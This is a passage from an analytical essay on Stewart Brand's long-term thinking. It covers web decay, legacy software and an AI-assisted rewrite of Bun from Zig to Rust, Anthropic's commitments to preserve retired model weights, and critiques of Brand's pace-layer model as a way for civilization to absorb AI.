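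Even so, the web has lasted better than Brand feared. He reported that it had a "memory" of about two months, a figure he got from Brewster Kahle, founder of the Internet Archive. In *Archiving Digital Cultural Artifacts*, Lyman and Kahle (1998) gave two months as the age of a typical page, not its lifespan, on a web that was doubling every year, though they also said that most pages disappeared each year. In Pew's sample, 62 per cent of pages were still there after ten years, although Pew did not check whether their contents had changed.

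Of the three failures, the lack of anyone to pay for upkeep is the one that came true. Media decayed as forecast, but routine copying dealt with it. Widely used formats mostly did not become obsolete, though obsolescence remains a serious threat to games, virtual worlds and other interactive works. P. W. Anderson was right to find the case for a library stronger than the case for a clock, but such a library needs a budget most of all. In 2019 MySpace, once the leading social network, lost millions of songs, videos and photos while moving its data. The formats were readable, and users who had kept their own copies lost nothing.

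### The "Legacy System from Hell"

Brand worried more about programs that stay in use. Big organizations run on old software that generations of programmers have patched and extended until nobody fully understands it. Programmers call these programs "legacy systems", and Brand wrote that getting one to do something new takes cautious experiments and some luck. He feared that the world's connected computers would become "The Legacy System from Hell". It would work badly and get worse every year, and no one would be able to repair it, control it or live without it.

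When Brand published this in November 1998, companies were searching old code for two-digit dates that would fail in the year 2000. They repaired enough, at enormous expense, for the date to pass with little disruption, which showed that people could still fix such systems. Rosenthal thought the internet's basic protocols were effectively impossible to change in incompatible ways because so much software depends on them. Brand dreaded this kind of rigidity, but it also helps keep old pages readable.

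AI has made replacing old software much cheaper. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) described moving Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Sumner created Bun and works at Anthropic, whose Claude model did the work. He spent three hours with Claude on a translation guide. One copy of the model then translated each file while two others checked for mistakes, with up to 64 copies working at once. At one stage they had about 16,000 compiler errors to fix. They then ran Bun's existing tests, which include more than a million checks, until everything passed. The job covered 535,496 lines, took 11 days and cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner thought three engineers would have needed a year.

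In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026), Andrew Kelley, the creator of Zig, asked why anyone should trust the tests to catch errors in a million lines of unreviewed new code when they had missed so many in the old code. Sumner says he read much of the code himself, but the objection has some force, since the tests missed 19 known faults, which his team later fixed. However, the new version fixed 128 bugs in the old one.

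Bun was also an unusually easy case. Gergely Orosz, in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, concluded that a project like this needs a motivated engineer who knows the code very well and an extremely robust set of tests. Bun was five years old and its creator was still in charge. Brand had in mind systems like a forty-year-old payroll program, which may have few tests and no surviving authors. Lanier's idea of constant use applies here, because a program that people constantly test is much easier to move.

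### Who understands the code?

Sumner argues that anyone who understood the Zig code will understand the Rust, because Claude kept the structure almost line by line. This doesn't help with code that AI writes from scratch. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) gave 35 students, academics and professional developers small programming tasks. Each participant wrote one solution alone and one with a chatbot, then looked for errors that the experimenters had planted in both solutions and in an unfamiliar third program.

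| Code | Planted errors found | Estimated time per error |
|---|---|---|
| Written alone | 88.5% | 32.5 seconds |
| Written with AI | 80% | 41.6 seconds |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 87.2 seconds |

People therefore understood AI-assisted code somewhat less well than their own, but much better than a stranger's. A stranger's code is the better comparison for a legacy system, since most people who maintain one did not write it. But the experiment used a fairly small AI model and tested people on short programs in the same session, so it is weak evidence of how well they would understand a large system ten years later.

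Reports from working programmers are more worrying. In *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era*, Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 blog posts, articles and other practitioner sources and found that a gap in understanding can grow unnoticed while the code works and the tests pass. One writer described a ten-minute repair turning into a four-hour investigation because nobody knew the system any more. These writers chose to write about the problem, so their accounts don't show how common it is. According to *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), some developers who cannot understand a bug hand it back to the AI and rely on tests to check the repair.

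This is close to what Brand feared, except that people who can't follow their own software may still be able to have it explained, repaired or replaced if they have a capable AI and good tests. They would then depend on the AI as well as on the software. The practitioners' remedies, which are similar to the archivists', are to record why each decision was made, keep changes small enough to review, and make sure somebody can explain the code before it goes into use.

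### Keeping retired AI models

AI models are digital records too, and companies replace them quickly. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it releases publicly, and of those it uses heavily in-house, for at least as long as the company exists. The weights are the numbers set by training that determine how a model behaves. Anthropic also promised to interview each model before retiring it and to keep the transcript with a report on the model's use, which would give later researchers something like an archivist's metadata. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, said in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that this went beyond anything he had seen at other AI laboratories.

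Storing a model's weights is cheaper than running the model. Anthropic says it retires models because the cost of serving them rises roughly in line with their number. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says the company retired that model in January 2026 but kept it available to paying users, without promising the same for other models. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* page says only that the company hopes to make past models public again "at some point".

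Brand distinguished between storing information and preserving it, and so far Anthropic has promised mainly storage. Like the WordStar file, weights are useless without software and hardware that can run them, and the 2025 commitment does not mention keeping either. A company's lifetime is also short by the standards of the Clock, and Anthropic names no library or other institution that would take over the weights if it closed. Publishing the weights would let many people keep copies, a long-standing protection against loss, but it would also let anyone run the models without the company's safeguards.

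## Pace layers, and whether a civilization can absorb AI

Brand's main answer to acceleration is a diagram of how a healthy civilization changes. The diagram has six pace layers, from fastest to slowest: fashion, commerce, infrastructure, governance, culture and nature. The fast layers try things out, while the slow ones keep what works and set limits. If Brand is right, a healthy civilization can absorb very disruptive technologies, perhaps including AI.

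### Where the layers come from

In the early 1970s the English architect Frank Duffy described a commercial building as four layers that change at different rates. The shell lasts about 50 years, the services about 15, and the interior walls 5 to 7, while people may move the furniture every month. Brand expanded the four layers to six in his 1994 book *How Buildings Learn*. The layers have to be able to change separately, because if a builder sets the water pipes in concrete, somebody has to break up the structure to mend a leak.

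Brand took his explanation of how layers survive shocks from the ecologists R. V. O'Neill and C. S. Holling. In a coniferous forest, a needle changes within a year, a tree's crown over several years, a patch of trees over decades and the whole forest over about a thousand years. If a fire destroys one patch, the surrounding forest can supply seeds to regrow it. Change also spreads from small things to large ones, because trees that cope better with pests or bad weather leave more offspring.

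Brand first drew the diagram for civilization with Eno in 1996. *Pace Layers Thinking* (Saffo and Brand, 2015), a talk with the forecaster Paul Saffo, included an early sketch in which the top layer was "Art" and the fourth was "Government". Brand changed these to "Fashion" and "Governance" after talking to Eno. The Long Now Foundation's website has a lightly edited version of the book's chapter on the layers, which explains the role of each one.

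| Layer | Job | Brand's example |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion | Experiments freely and gives commerce its energy | New car models every year |
| Commerce | Exploits new things and helps pay for infrastructure | Global markets and digital networks |
| Infrastructure | Gives high returns after a long delay | Sewers, roads, schools and science |
| Governance | Restrains commerce and supports infrastructure | Laws, and charities that serve the public |
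| Culture | Preserves language, religion and custom | Zodiac names that have lasted for millennia |
| Nature | Sustains everything above it | Climate, forests and water |

Suppose cycling becomes a craze in a city. Shops start selling more bicycles, the council builds lanes, the traffic laws change, and a generation later people think of cycling as the normal way to get to work. Most crazes die in the first year and never affect the law, which is what Brand means by "fast proposes, slow disposes". The slower parts of the city also help it absorb shocks. When a chain of bicycle shops goes bankrupt, the roads and the courts are still there, so another firm can take its place.

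### Conditions and failures

The scheme works only if each layer can keep its own pace. Brand says commerce may "instruct" the slower layers but must not control them, because it is too short-sighted. He warns that if governments let companies exploit nature at a commercial pace, the forests, fisheries and aquifers that everyone depends on will be lost.

In 1973 the mathematician Colin Clark showed why a purely commercial owner might destroy a fishery on purpose. Suppose the fish are worth $100 million, the stock grows by 3 per cent a year, and fishing costs nothing. An owner who catches only the growth earns $3 million a year indefinitely, while one who catches everything and invests the money at 6 per cent earns $6 million a year. A slow-growing stock is therefore safe only if something other than profit, such as a legal quota, limits the catch.

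Brand's main example of governance overreaching is the Soviet Union. Its rulers ignored the limits of culture and nature and forced commerce and art to follow five-year plans. Brand argues that this cut the state off from both support and new ideas, so it was "doomed". But he was writing after the collapse. The Soviet Union lasted about seventy years, and an observer in 1960 could not have used the diagram to predict how much longer it had. China also still publishes five-year plans. Brand could plausibly reply that China gave commerce back its own pace after 1978, but that would again be explaining something that has already happened.

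When an audience member asked about the diagram in 2015, Brand called it "a data free document". In *Pace Layers*, Bruce Sterling calls the idea "a form of Californian mysticism" that nobody can measure or falsify, though he uses it often because the results are plausible and sound like common sense.

Sterling also orders the layers differently, placing infrastructure below governance because industries and bureaucracies outlast elected politicians. He points out that Russia kept exporting oil under the Soviet government, Yeltsin and Putin. Brand and Sterling can therefore explain the same country with two different diagrams. This makes the scheme more like a checklist of which parts of a society to look at than a theory of what will happen to them.

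Brand mostly describes new technology as a shock to the fast layers, which the slower ones underneath help to steady. Sterling thinks that change mostly spreads upward, as a fire on the ground floor reaches the roof, and he lists AI and Singularities with earthquakes and famines among changes in nature. If he is right about AI, there is no slower layer beneath it to absorb the shock. Brand gives a similar warning in his own chapter. The Akkadian empire, which he calls the world's first, lasted only about a century before a three-hundred-year drought destroyed it.

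### The book's two views of the Singularity

In chapter 4, Brand calls the Singularity "a frightening prospect for humanity". But in the pace-layers chapter, he writes that "we don't have to fear" runaway feedback loops, such as the Singularity, crashing the whole system, and that such disruption "can usually be isolated and absorbed". These quotations come from the online text, which differs slightly from the 1999 version. For example, the online text has "a durable society" where the original, as quoted by Saffo and Brand, has "a healthy society".

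The two passages are easier to reconcile if the layers are the "correctives" that Brand asks for in chapter 4. He uses the same word in the later chapter, where he says the layers provide "corrective, stabilizing feedback". But in chapter 4 he tells readers to *begin* building correctives, and the layers have existed for thousands of years. Brand probably means that the layers protect a civilization only while they are healthy, and that people still have to work to keep them healthy. He was not sure they were healthy. He thought digital networks and global markets were speeding up commerce, and he called this one of the stresses of the time.

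On this reading, "we don't have to fear" is still too strong. A danger that people can usually absorb may be worth fearing if the exception would be very bad. In 1973 the ecologist Holling defined resilience as a system's ability to absorb change and persist, and he stressed that this ability has limits. For example, a lake can take in fertilizer for years with little visible effect, then quickly turn green and stay that way.

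Timing is another difficulty. Suppose a government needs three years to pass a law about a new technology. If the technology doubles in power every 18 months, it is four times as powerful when the law takes effect. If it doubles every three months, it is 4,096 times as powerful, and the law may be useless. A slow layer can't react quickly enough to stop a fast loop, so it has to rely on limits that are already in place, such as existing liability law, planning rules or the supply of electricity. This favours the argument in chapter 4, since people have to build such limits before they need them.

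The pace-layers chapter also helps explain why Brand could assume in chapter 4 that people would somehow dodge the Singularity. He thought civilization already had a way to cope, but he didn't show that it would work on an event as fast as the one he described.

### Brand on AI since 2024

Brand has become more confident since then. In a 2024 essay for Long Now, he listed AI with overpopulation, the Y2K computer bug, climate change and nuclear war as threats that people claim will end civilization. He accepted that most of them were serious, but thought that calling any of them *certain* to end civilization was an exaggeration that "poisons public discourse".

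However, few people who worry about AI claim to be certain, and a 5 per cent chance of losing civilization would justify a great deal of effort. Y2K is also a poor example of a false alarm, because the warnings prompted the repairs.

In the same essay, Brand argued that global civilization is robust *because* it is complex. The ecologist Robert May had given a reason to doubt this in 1972. He considered a large system whose parts affect one another at random but would each settle down if left alone. Such a system is almost always stable when *σ*√(*SC*) is below 1 and almost always unstable when it is above 1, where *S* is the number of parts, *C* the share of possible links that exist and *σ* the typical strength of a link. With *σ* = 0.2 and *C* = 0.1, increasing the number of parts from 100 to 400 raises *σ*√(*SC*) from 0.63 to 1.26, which makes a stable system unstable.

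May's result does not refute Brand, because real ecosystems and societies are not wired at random. But it shows that complexity alone does not protect a system. Brand's argument also requires the links to have the right structure, with slow parts that most shocks do not reach. Anything that connects all the parts more tightly could weaken that structure, and a few AI models used everywhere might connect them in this way.

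In January 2026, Brand told Carroll that AIs were mostly "incredibly useful". He was talking about everyday annoyances, such as a chatbot that answers the wrong question, and said people learn from these failures too. He also raised a larger worry, that a global civilization has no backup, whereas when earlier civilizations fell, others carried on elsewhere. He was still "pretty sure" that being global made civilization more resilient, partly because its regions differ and can learn from one another's mistakes. He compared this to the extinction of the passenger pigeon, which alerted Theodore Roosevelt and others in time to save the American bison.

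In February, Brand gave EconTalk (2026) his fullest account of how society would manage AI. He expected AI to fail in small ways, which would teach researchers, and in big ways, which would lead societies to decide how to control it. It would also fail in "global ways", because countries would use it differently and some would put it to military use. He expected some frightening events, but noted that people had found ways to live with poison gas, machine guns and nuclear weapons. He advised adopting a new technology, getting to know it, and then correcting the problems that appear. He thought the dangers people imagine beforehand were often creative but "irrelevant", because other things go wrong instead.

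This is almost the reverse of chapter 4, where he wanted people to warn early. Learning from failure works well for most faults, because they leave people able to learn, but it works badly for a failure that nobody can undo. Governments set up hotlines and inspections for nuclear weapons without waiting for a nuclear war. They acted on wars they had only imagined, as well as on near misses and the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

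In April, Brand sounded less sure that people could keep up. In The Ezra Klein Show's *Stewart Brand, Silicon Valley’s Favorite Prophet, on Life’s Most Important Principle* (2026), he compared people dealing with AI to redwood trees trying to communicate with a hummingbird. The bird may live in the tree, but it moves too quickly for the tree to pay it much attention. He said AI was adding new kinds of pace layers to the world, and that "we can engineer at these levels more than we can understand". His remedy was specialists who understand AI in depth and can tell everyone else what is happening.

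The image of the redwood and the hummingbirds fits the pace-layer diagram if AI is simply a new layer above fashion. But the slow layers are supposed to select from what the fast ones propose, and a redwood has no way to select among hummingbirds. Brand's plan therefore depends heavily on the specialists, who would need access to what the companies know and enough independence to speak up.

### If every layer speeds up

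deepfates (2026), in *Attention is All You Need*, offers a different picture. The writer, who has worked on AI and helped to stage a mock funeral for a retired AI model in 2025, argues that AI will not filter slowly through society as earlier technologies did. People run companies, governments and cultures by talking, paying attention and coordinating with one another, and AI can now take part in all of this. As a result, its arrival "accelerates all the pace layers at once".

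If so, Brand's system loses its steady part. Institutions are slow partly because their work takes effort. Somebody has to draft a law, read the objections and persuade the doubters. If AI made all of this nearly effortless, a parliament could rewrite its laws every month, and courts and citizens would have no settled rules to rely on. Brand blames the catastrophes of the French and Russian revolutions on sudden changes of governance.

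The best reply is that AI can't speed up every layer equally. A child still takes about eighteen years to grow up, and a forest takes centuries. People can also deliberately keep institutions slow. An amendment to the US Constitution needs the approval of three-quarters of the states, however quickly somebody drafts it. AI would therefore probably widen the differences in speed between the layers.

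This reply preserves the order of the layers but doesn't justify Brand's confidence in them, because when the layers are stretched further apart, a fast one can do more damage before a slower one responds. The objection also shows that much of the slowness Brand values came from the amount of human effort that tasks required, rather than from deliberate safeguards. Where tasks come to require less effort, people will have to decide which delays to keep.

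### A record with no gaps

Brand also draws confidence from history. He wrote in 2024 that civilization has continued "with no gaps" since the first cities, even though particular civilizations often die. He told Carroll that this had been true for at least 8,000 years.

An unbroken record of survival is weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody would be here to record a failure that killed everyone. Suppose the chance of human extinction had been 1 in 1,000 every year. The chance of surviving 8,000 years would be about 1 in 3,000, but historians in a world that survived would find the same unbroken record as historians in a much safer one. In a 2010 paper, Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called this effect the "anthropic shadow" and argued that it leads people to underestimate how often the worst disasters happen.

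But the effect hides only disasters that leave no observers, and Brand was writing about civilization rather than the species. If every city had fallen in 3000 BCE and people had started again a thousand years later, archaeologists could have found the gap. They know, for example, that the Greeks lost writing for about four centuries after their Bronze Age palaces fell. Brand's record is therefore fair evidence that worldwide but recoverable collapses have been rare.

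In 2019 Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall used the 200,000 years that *Homo sapiens* has existed to estimate the risk of human extinction from natural causes. They concluded that it was almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 a year, and that survivorship bias was unlikely to change the estimate much. But they said that no similar guarantee was possible for risks our ancestors did not face, which would include AI.

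That limit is a bigger problem for Brand than observer selection. When the western Roman Empire fell, the eastern half survived for another thousand years and China was hardly affected. For most of history, civilizations could fail separately, so the historical record offers little evidence about a single connected civilization with a technology it has never used before.

### Helpful and harmful delay

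Brand's chapter gives a twentieth-century example of a slow layer usefully holding back a fast one. Preservation societies persuaded cities to stop demolishing old buildings as fast as developers wanted. Tenants could still come and go as business required, but the buildings stayed. Even New York, which Brand says was once the most demolition-driven city in America, began to preserve its downtown.

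A town could restrain AI in much the same way by refusing permission for a data centre, without anyone needing to understand how AI works. This control would be limited, because the company could build in another town and the refusal would not affect what companies do with the AI they already have.

Brand says we shouldn't deplore slow institutions when technology changes quickly, because being slow is "their job". That makes sense for a court or a constitution, where delay gives people time to reject bad ideas. It makes less sense for repairs. If AI finds security flaws in software faster than people can fix them, the delay only leaves the software open to attack, and attackers can use AI to look for the same flaws. The diagram does not distinguish between useful delay and delay caused by a shortage of workers.

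Brand's recent work on maintenance is more helpful here. He told EconTalk that he expected AI to take over much of the routine upkeep that programmers call "toil" by noticing when something is about to fail and fixing it. This is a reasonable hope, since AI can already rewrite well-tested programs quickly. But somebody still has to decide whether a repair is safe, and Brand told Carroll that skilled maintainers end up having to know more about a system than its designers.
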